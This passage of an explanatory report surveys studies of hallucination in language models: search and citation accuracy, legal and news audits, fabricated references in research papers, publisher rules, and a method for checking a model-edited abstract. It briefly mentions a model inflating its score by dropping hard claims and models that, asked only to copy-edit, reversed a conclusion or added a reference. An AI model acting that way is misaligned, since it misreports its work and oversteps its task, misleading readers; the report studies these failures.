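| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
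| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Search lowered GPT-5.2's average rate across the four fields from 53.8% to 38.2% and Claude's from 60.0% to 30.2%, the best result of any model in the paper. Both models came out in late 2025, and current ones may do better.

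Search helped on average, but GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal cases, and so did Claude's on programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but a large benefit would have been visible with this many answers. On legal cases, longer reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, its rate fell to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 35.6% when it searched at the default setting. Claude gained almost nothing from more reasoning.

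For the research questions, the paper also gives the rate of failed references. Subtracting it from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't back them:

| Model | Reference failed | Real source, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
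| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search cut failed references by about four fifths for both GPT-5.2 and Claude. It also halved how often Claude cited a real source for something the source didn't support, but hardly changed how often GPT-5.2 did so. With search, about half of the claims for which GPT-5.2 cited a real source went beyond what that source supported.

One likely reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude did, presumably after reading only an abstract or a search snippet. Claude cited more encyclopedias, which are web pages it could read in full. Claude's lower rate helps readers who want claims to match their citations, but someone writing a literature review might still prefer to be sent to the papers.

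A low rate could also mean that a model says less. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* points out that a model can raise its share of supported claims by dropping the difficult ones. The HalluHard researchers argue that checking five claims from every answer reduces this problem. Checking the same number each time stops long answers from counting for more than short ones, but a model that made only safe, obvious claims would still score well.

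### Errors that carry over to later turns

In the legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next. The researchers suggest that models build on their own mistakes, because their earlier answers stay in the conversation as part of the text they read. Errors also carried over in DELEGATE-52, where an entry lost in one edit was missing from the document used for the next.

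The researchers counted how many of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. This happened with 34 of 166 (20%) for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning and 10 of 256 (4%) for Claude Opus 4.5. Some errors do persist, but a 4% repeat rate can't account for much of a rise in errors. The later questions may also have been harder, because the model playing the user had instructions to ask something specific that built on the discussion, and specific questions tend to need more obscure facts.

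In programming conversations, by contrast, models hallucinated less in later turns. Those conversations typically started with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the models less opportunity to invent things. So whether a long conversation leads to more hallucinations depends on how the questions change.

A side experiment with 350 short questions suggests that a model most needs to search when the subject is real but obscure. Some questions were about things that don't exist, such as the height of "Mount Everbriar", and others were about real but obscure things, such as a paper with six citations. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented works of art and papers, and more likely to make something up about the obscure real ones. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's tendency to decline.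 However, a search on an obscure subject may find only a poor page or none.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy products built on retrieval. In 2023, Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Their study of these tools was the first to be preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plan before they saw any results.

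"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested three legal research products with search, and GPT-4 without it, on just over 200 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. Some questions asked about the law in a particular place or period, and some contained a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4.

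A simple citation check would miss one of the errors. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The older decisions that set out the test are real, and a search program that matches subjects will find them readily, but it needs other information to detect that they no longer apply.

These products have changed since, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. *HalluHard* tested legal questions later, but it used general web search instead of a legal database and counted claims instead of answers, so its rates of 33% to 36% don't show that the field hasn't improved. Results on Harvey's benchmark of legal work are more encouraging. Astra for Law, which can search a legal index, made very few material hallucinations, but so did GPT-6.2 Astra without the index. The low rates must therefore come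 mostly from the models and from the contracts and memos that the benchmark supplies.

### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international studies of how AI assistants answer news questions. It followed a smaller project by the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages. Professional journalists graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer kept opinion separate from fact.

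*AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary from the broadcasting trade association AIB, reports that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31%, attributions were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

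The 45% figure covers answers with any significant problem, not just false ones. At least 25% of all answers had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy, and many of those were probably true statements with a bad attribution or none. That is still serious for a news organisation, because a reader may blame the broadcaster for a claim it never made. At least 6% of the answers had both attribution problems and major inaccuracies, since the shares for each, 31% and 20%, add up to 51%, which is 6 points more than 45%.

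A companion toolkit by EBU and BBC staff describes these faults in more detail. Like *HalluHard*, it separates invented sources or links from inaccurate or unverifiable claims about what a source said. It also lists a fault particular to news, crediting a story to an outlet that only republished it.

The EBU (2025) reported some improvement since the BBC's first study. The assistants have changed a great deal since then, and the 2026 tests use different questions, so they can't show whether the 45% has fallen. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one of the questions. After Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, Kremlin-aligned accounts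 blamed Ukraine, and the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

The chatbots mostly rejected such falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. Both kinds of system can search, so access to documents can't explain the difference. The summaries may depend more heavily on the pages that rank highest for the question's wording, and a question with a false premise tends to bring up pages that share it. But the test used only 30 questions on one kind of falsehood and left out ordinary news.

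An answer can also mislead when its facts are accurate, and checking each sentence against its source would not reveal this. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes audits in which chatbots got the facts right but failed on context and judgement in ways that could lend credibility to conspiracy theories.

### Citations in medical and scientific answers

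In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sources that models cite in medical answers support what the answers say. Their system, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into statements, opens the cited pages and has a model decide whether any of them supports each statement. They applied it to seven models and 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and had doctors check a sample of the verdicts.

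Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better models, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

Those two figures together suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but roughly half of GPT-4o's answers were. This could happen if some searches found a useful page and others didn't. Many of the unsupported statements are probably true, since much of what a model writes about common illnesses will be correct whether or not the cited page mentions it.

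A system designed around its sources can do better than a general chatbot that can search. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built OpenScholar to answer scientific questions from a collection of 45 million open-access papers. It drafts an answer, criticises the draft, searches again for missing information and checks the citations. On their test, GPT-4o without search invented between 78% and 90% of the papers it cited, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. This comparison is with a model recalling references from memory, which is one of the least reliable ways to produce them. The test also covers only fields in which many papers are free to read.

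### Does search remove hallucinations?

Search has come closest to eliminating hallucinations in the case of invented sources, though it has not eliminated them, despite some companies' promises. A system can copy titles and links from its search results instead of generating them from memory. In *HalluHard*, failed references fell from roughly a third of claims to about 7% with search. Search also helps with facts that are too recent or too obscure for the model to have learned. On Google's FACTS Search questions, which models mostly can't answer from memory, Gemini 3 Pro was right 84% of the time.

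Claims that go beyond their source are the main error that remains. Search also makes new factual errors possible, such as those from relying on an overruled judgment, a propaganda page or an article about a similar drug. These errors are probably more persuasive than a plain guess because they come with a working link. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, so a citation that doesn't support its sentence can easily go unnoticed.

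### A vetted document and one the system picked

How much a user gains by supplying the document depends mostly on how often the search would have found an equally good one. Let f be the chance that the search finds a page with the correct answer, r the chance that the model answers correctly when it has the page, and w the chance that it answers correctly when it doesn't. Then

chance of a correct answer = f × r + (1 − f) × w

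Suppose the search finds a page with the answer 80% of the time, and the model is right 95% of the time with such a page and 30% of the time without one. The system will then answer 82% of questions correctly (0.76 + 0.06). If the user supplies a page with the answer, the figure rises to 95%. With the same search, even a model that was always right when given such a page would reach only 86%.

The gap narrows when the system searches a small, reliable collection. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment with the German guideline on oral cancer, the search found the right passage 92% of the time, and the judge flagged only 4% of the answers. Experts had written the guideline and the researchers had chosen it, so people had vetted the source before the system searched it, which isn't the case when a system searches the open web.

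If a user's own document is old or doesn't contain the answer, a document the system finds may be a better source. The report of the migraine trial gives the wrong enrolment and omits the twelve weeks. A search that found the trial's registration would correct the enrolment and supply the twelve weeks. For a question such as whether a judgment is still good law, the user may not have a document that settles it.

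Checking the answer also takes more work when the system picks the documents. With a vetted report, the reader compares each claim with one text, but with retrieved pages, the reader has to open each source, find the passage, decide whether it supports the whole sentence and judge whether the page is reliable and current. These checks still won't reveal a better source that the search missed. In the migraine example, every page the system found could be accurate, and the reader would still not learn that the trial ended after twelve weeks.

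## Advice and rules for researchers

In *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute urged scientists to use models to convert accurate material from one form into another, and not to supply facts, references or whole articles. They based this advice on how easy it is to check an answer against one vetted document. Models have since become much better at answering questions, so the restriction now looks too strict for some purposes. But thousands of published papers cite works that don't exist, and journals, conferences and the preprint server arXiv have begun to penalise the authors.

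### What a zero-shot translator does

The term "zero-shot translation" comes from machine translation. A system trained on Japanese–English and Korean–English texts may also be able to translate Japanese into Korean, although it has seen no examples of that pair. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term more broadly, for tasks in which the user supplies the information and chooses the new form, and the model need not have been trained for that particular combination. Examples include turning bullet points into prose, data into code that draws a graph, or a technical text into plain language. Another is converting data between the formats used by different laboratory machines, which people often do by hand.

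Their main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. On 1 October 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise it from memory. The answer included the false claim that organisations need explicit consent to process personal data. Consent is only one of several legal bases, which also include contracts and legal obligations. The researchers then supplied a list of the legal bases, adapted from guidance by the UK's data protection regulator, and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. In that summary, consent was correctly presented as one of many possibilities.

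The mistake is easy to believe because the law does require explicit consent in some cases involving sensitive data, such as health records. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry more about subtle errors like this than about obvious ones. They show only one answer to each prompt, from one model, so the example illustrates their advice but doesn't measure how much it helps.

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab uses the comparison with translation more loosely than Mittelstadt and colleagues, for whom the point of translation is that the user can check the output against the source. The Lab calls language models "universal translators", and its examples include turning an X-ray into a diagnosis and a client's facts into a legal brief. It does not claim that such translations are accurate. A diagnosis contains a judgement that isn't on the X-ray, so a reader can't check it just by comparing the two.

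### Does the argument still hold?

The 2023 argument has three premises:

- Developers do not build models to tell the truth.
- Users can vet a source before they supply it.
- Users can check the output against the source.

Mittelstadt and colleagues support the claim about truth by pointing out that models learn from text that includes jokes, fiction and false statements. Human raters then reward answers that seem helpful, but can't judge facts beyond their own knowledge. The press release, *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers* (2023), adds that a model can repeat a falsehood from its training data or make up a new one. Kalai and colleagues' work on why models guess supports much of this.

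Mittelstadt and colleagues wanted scientists to treat models as unscientific for as long as they remained cut off from the facts and "incapable of genuinely expressing uncertainty". The second condition now applies to some models much more than to others, because some decline most of the questions they can't answer while others still guess at more than half of them.

The claim about vetting is sound, but it leaves most of the work to the user. Someone who can compile an accurate list of legal bases has already done the research, so the model saves them only the writing. Vetting is also important because recent models repeat nearly all the false statements in a text they are told to rely on.

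Checking the output against the source doesn't catch every error. A reader can quickly compare a number or a name, but it is harder to notice when a summary states a finding more broadly than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee found this error in many of the summaries they tested.

The argument also assumes that the source contains everything the output needs. A retraction in July 2026 shows what can happen when it doesn't. *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) reports on a commentary in the journal *PNAS*. The commentary's authors gave Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a medical database, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. They did not check the result, and the journal could not find most of the more than a dozen references in public databases.

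Converting a PubMed ID into a citation tests a model's memory, even though it looks like a simple change of format. The ID doesn't contain a title, an author or a journal, so a model that doesn't look it up has to recall the details or guess them. Mittelstadt and colleagues warned about a similar problem in programming. A model that writes code for an obscure library may call functions that don't exist, so the user has to supply the library's documentation too.

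They also caution that supplying a source is not "a silver bullet", because false information can still enter the output. They ask whether scientists should want to hand over writing at all, since writing is part of how scientists think and form new ideas, a concern that would remain even with better models.

### The case for wider use

A researcher who doesn't know which papers exist can't supply them, so a model that only transforms supplied text is little help in finding literature. This mattered little in 2023, because models were very bad at finding literature anyway. In an experiment that year, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. When Queen and Zou (2026) reused the prompts in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a citation, though some other models still did.

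Queen and Zou retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Of these findings, 22 had largely disappeared, including fabricated citations. False statements about niche subjects, which researchers often ask about, had become less common but still occurred.

Newer models are not always more reliable either. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. GPT-5.1 made up 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one made-up citation.

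Demanding more references may not help. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems write 36 academic documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid references, while open prompts more often led to unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a model that must cite something may invent a reference when it has no suitable one.

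Wider use is easiest to justify when a researcher treats the model's references as leads and opens each one, because a false reference then wastes only a minute and never reaches the paper. The 2023 advice is still a good default when the output goes straight into a manuscript, where wider use is hardest to justify.

### False references at computer science conferences

Many researchers evidently don't open the references. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. It reported 100 confirmed fabricated citations in just over 50 papers, about 1% of those it scanned. At least three reviewers had read each paper. A month earlier, it had found 50 fabricated citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference.

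Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found a higher rate in *Phantom References*: about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two likely fabricated references. Their program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several databases, then searches the web for any it can't find. It counts a reference as a failure only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong, and ignores small errors such as the wrong year.

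Usually fewer than 1% of references were false, but a paper has many references. If 0.7% of references were false and they were spread at random, about 5% of papers with 50 references would contain two or more. The two NeurIPS results differ, probably because GPTZero found hundreds of fabrications but listed only 100 that it had confirmed, while RefChecker's total includes all the likely ones.

Fabricated references are also rising at other conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from three conferences on language processing and found nearly 300 with at least one fabricated reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed fabrications at SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

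### How many false references there are in total

Automatic searches for fabricated references produce many false alarms. For *Testing Our Foundations*, the researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. The corrected version used references taken from the papers' source files and reported a rate of about 0.14%. Most of the supposed fabrications came from errors in extracting and classifying the references.

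False alarms matter even more in very large audits. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers with 125 million references. If a program wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000, it would produce 12,500 false alarms. The audit's lead author, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, "Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?", 2026). His team checked references in several stages, using a language model and independent human reviewers among other methods, and reached 91% accuracy.

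According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. Topaz, whose team did the audit, said the rate was about 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. This is a particular concern in medicine, because clinical guidelines draw on reviews. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had received neither a correction nor a retraction.

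Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references from arXiv, two other preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. They did not try to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated. They counted the references whose titles they could not find in large databases or on Google Scholar, and compared the share with its level before ChatGPT. In simplified form:

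estimated fabrications = (share not found now − share not found before ChatGPT) × number of references

Some real works are always missing from the databases, and the subtraction is meant to exclude them. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law). Zhao and colleagues estimate the total excess for 2025 at 146,932 references, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

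The two audits give very different estimates of the number of fabricated references in biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found over more than three years in their *Lancet* audit. Zhao's rate per reference is over 20 times the *Lancet* audit's rate for early 2026. Topaz and colleagues counted only references they could identify as fabricated, so they probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues count any rise in titles they can't find, which could include real works if authors now cite more obscure sources. Both audits find a steep rise starting around the middle of 2024, so the trend is much better established than the total.

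Neither audit proves that a language model wrote a particular false reference. Zhao and colleagues found more false references in fields and papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports a link to language models. But Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one non-existent work to papers apparently published in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Google Scholar lists cited works even when it has no copy of them, so an old mistake can look like a real publication and spread.

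### Who cites them, and who finds out

Most of the affected papers have only a few false references. Zhao and colleagues found little growth in the number of papers where at least half of the references were missing from the databases. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications were more likely to cite works that don't exist. This pattern suggests that many people take a list of mostly real references from a model and don't notice the false ones.

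Experts make the same mistake. Topaz began his audit after a chatbot he was using to polish a commentary added a fake reference. He knew that models hallucinate and had checked the references, but he missed the fake one, which a journal editor later questioned.

The usual checks stop only a minority of non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the suspect references were still there. Some of these are presumably real works missing from the databases, which editors would have no reason to remove, so journals may do somewhat better than this figure suggests.

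Scholars named in a false reference may never hear about it. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an exception, in which the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to tell researchers that the journal had published false citations of their work. One of them, Sarah Richardson, was used to finding invented citations in her students' essays but was surprised to hear from an editor about a false citation of her own work.

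### Penalties

NeurIPS and ICLR both treat fabricated citations as grounds for rejecting or retracting a paper, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. 李 and 梅 describe two such retractions by journals besides the *PNAS* commentary: a study of fertility in Hong Kong and an article on medical ethics by an American high school student. The student had used AI to find and understand sources and did not check the references before submitting.

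*The Lancet* screens submissions for references it can't find in databases. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (an interview about "ghost references"), its deputy editor Sabine Kleinert told 林 (2026) that the journal rejects papers with fabricated citations or undeclared improper use of AI, even if it had begun to accept them. It may contact the authors' institution if the problem is widespread. She said current tools can't reliably detect the most realistic fabrications.

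arXiv has announced the toughest penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, set out a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. 404 Media lists his examples, which include hallucinated references and a model's leftover remark that the author should fill in the real numbers. As Tay points out, Dietterich announced this in a thread on X and not on arXiv's own site, though he later explained it to *Nature*.

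The original announcement required banned authors to have any later paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. The policy sounded more flexible by July, when arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that some authors would have to submit peer-reviewed work, and that the restriction typically ends after three such papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, but it lets collaborations with thousands of members find and punish the person at fault themselves.

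Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. The computing is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference for about $0.04 a paper. Zhao and colleagues' collection includes an average of about 21,500 arXiv preprints a month, so the same check would cost less than $1,000 a month. Having people review the results would cost more, but it is needed because most flagged references may turn out to be real and a wrong accusation could lose an author a year's access.

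### What researchers have to disclose

These penalties are for failing to check. Other rules cover what authors must disclose when they use AI properly. The European Commission's living guidelines on generative AI in research, the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and Springer Nature's policy differ on whether correcting an author's language counts as the same kind of use as generating content. The table describes the versions in force in 2025. All three organisations revise their rules, so authors should check the latest text.

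| Rules | Separate language editing from generating content? | What authors should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes. Basic writing support does not count as substantial use | Tools used substantially, and how they affected the research; prompts and outputs where relevant |
| Medical journal editors | Not as an exemption. The kind of use determines where authors report it | Any use in producing the work: writing help in the acknowledgements, analysis and figures in the methods |
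| Springer Nature | Yes. It exempts "AI assisted copy editing" of text that people wrote | Other uses of language models, normally in the methods |

The Commission's guidelines are advisory. They give reviewing literature, interpreting data and developing hypotheses as examples of AI uses that could be substantial. The medical editors also ask authors to describe their use of AI in the cover letter. All three sets of rules leave humans responsible for the final text, and neither the medical editors nor Springer Nature allows a chatbot to be an author.

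An author who asks a model to correct the grammar of an abstract would therefore have to report this to a journal that follows the medical editors' recommendations, but not to a Springer Nature journal. Springer Nature's exemption works well if the model only corrects grammar. But when Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku to do only that, it reversed a student's conclusion, and the chatbot that polished Topaz's commentary added a reference. Whether an edit counts as copy editing should depend on what the model changed as well as what the author requested, so the author has to compare the two versions.

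### Checking a 300-word abstract

Suppose the authors of the invented migraine trial have corrected the enrolment to 204 and want a model to improve the English of their 300-word abstract. These are four of its sentences:

> We enrolled 204 adults with migraine and treated them for twelve weeks. Patients who took the drug had, on average, three fewer attacks a month than patients who took a placebo. The drug did not reduce the length of attacks. These results may not apply to people with chronic migraine.

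Researchers should first check the abstract against their data, because a model will probably copy any error that remains. They should then save the checked version as a file that nobody changes, and compare every later draft with it. Laban and colleagues found that damage builds up over repeated edits, which is a good reason to keep a fixed original, though no experiment has tested this step by itself.

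The request should set clear limits, for example: "Correct the grammar and shorten any sentence over 30 words. Keep as much of the original wording as possible. Do not change any number, name, negation or qualification, and do not add information. List anything that looks factually wrong separately."

Evidence supports part of this wording. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on code, asking models to preserve the original made their edits smaller. In Karpo and Chernodub's tests on essays, it made corrections more precise, although the models missed more errors. A general request for accuracy is a poor substitute, since it made summaries less cautious in one experiment and revisions too hesitant in another. The 30-word limit and the separate list of suspected errors are based on judgement.

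Suppose the model returns this:

> We enrolled 204 adults with migraine and treated them for twelve weeks. The drug reduces migraine attacks by three a month compared with placebo. It did not shorten attacks. These results may not apply to people with chronic migraine, who often overuse painkillers.

The authors now compare the versions with a program, such as a word processor's "compare documents" command or the programmer's tool `git diff --word-diff`. An ordinary reading of the new text isn't enough, because all four sentences sound reasonable. The comparison shows three changes:

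| Original | Edited | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who took the drug had, on average, three fewer attacks a month | The drug reduces migraine attacks by three a month | Reject. It drops "on average" and turns a result of the trial into a general claim |
| The drug did not reduce the length of attacks | It did not shorten attacks | Accept. The meaning is the same |
| people with chronic migraine | people with chronic migraine, who often overuse painkillers | Reject, unless the authors have a source and want to add the claim |

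A word-by-word comparison reliably finds changes because an ordinary program checks every word, but it doesn't show which changes matter. If the model has reworded most of the abstract, the comparison will mark nearly everything, and it's usually best to reject the draft and ask for a smaller edit.

Next, the authors check the details that are most likely to change the meaning. A short program can list the following items in each version and report any that appear in only one:

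- numbers, including those written as words, with their units
- names of people, drugs, places and organisations
- negations, such as "not", "no", "without" and "neither"
- hedges, such as "may", "suggests", "about" and "on average"

In the example, the numbers match and both versions contain "not" twice, but the list of hedges shows that the model dropped "on average". Only the full comparison shows the change from "had" to "reduces". Matching lists also don't prove that the meaning is intact. If the model swapped the results of the drug and placebo groups, the numbers would still match. Claude Haiku's reversed claim would also pass the check for negations, because it kept the word "not" and swapped the things the student was comparing.

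Authors therefore have to read each changed sentence beside the original. Experiments have documented all these kinds of error, so looking for them is justified, but the word lists are a matter of judgement. Nobody has measured how many errors the lists catch in abstracts.

The last task is to trace each new claim to a source. The comment about painkillers may well be true, but nothing in the trial supports it. Since an abstract should report what is in the paper, the authors can delete the comment. In an introduction they might keep it, but they would have to find a publication and read the passage that supports the claim. Looking up the title shows only that the publication exists. In the *HalluHard* tests, models with search often cited real sources that did not support what they had written.

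If the authors also want the abstract in Spanish, they can't compare it with the English word by word. They could have a model translate the Spanish back into English in a new session and compare the result with the original, as the Harvard Library Innovation Lab did with a set of conference slides. This catches only some errors. On one slide about library users, ChatGPT translated "patrons" as *mecenas*, which means patrons of the arts. Translating that back could easily give "patrons" again and hide the mistake, so a Spanish-speaking colleague should read the translation too.

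A second model can look for further problems, but authors shouldn't rely on its approval, because judge models miss many unsupported claims. A careful person can check every change in 300 words in a few minutes. The saved comparison also helps with disclosure, because it shows whether the accepted changes went beyond copy editing.
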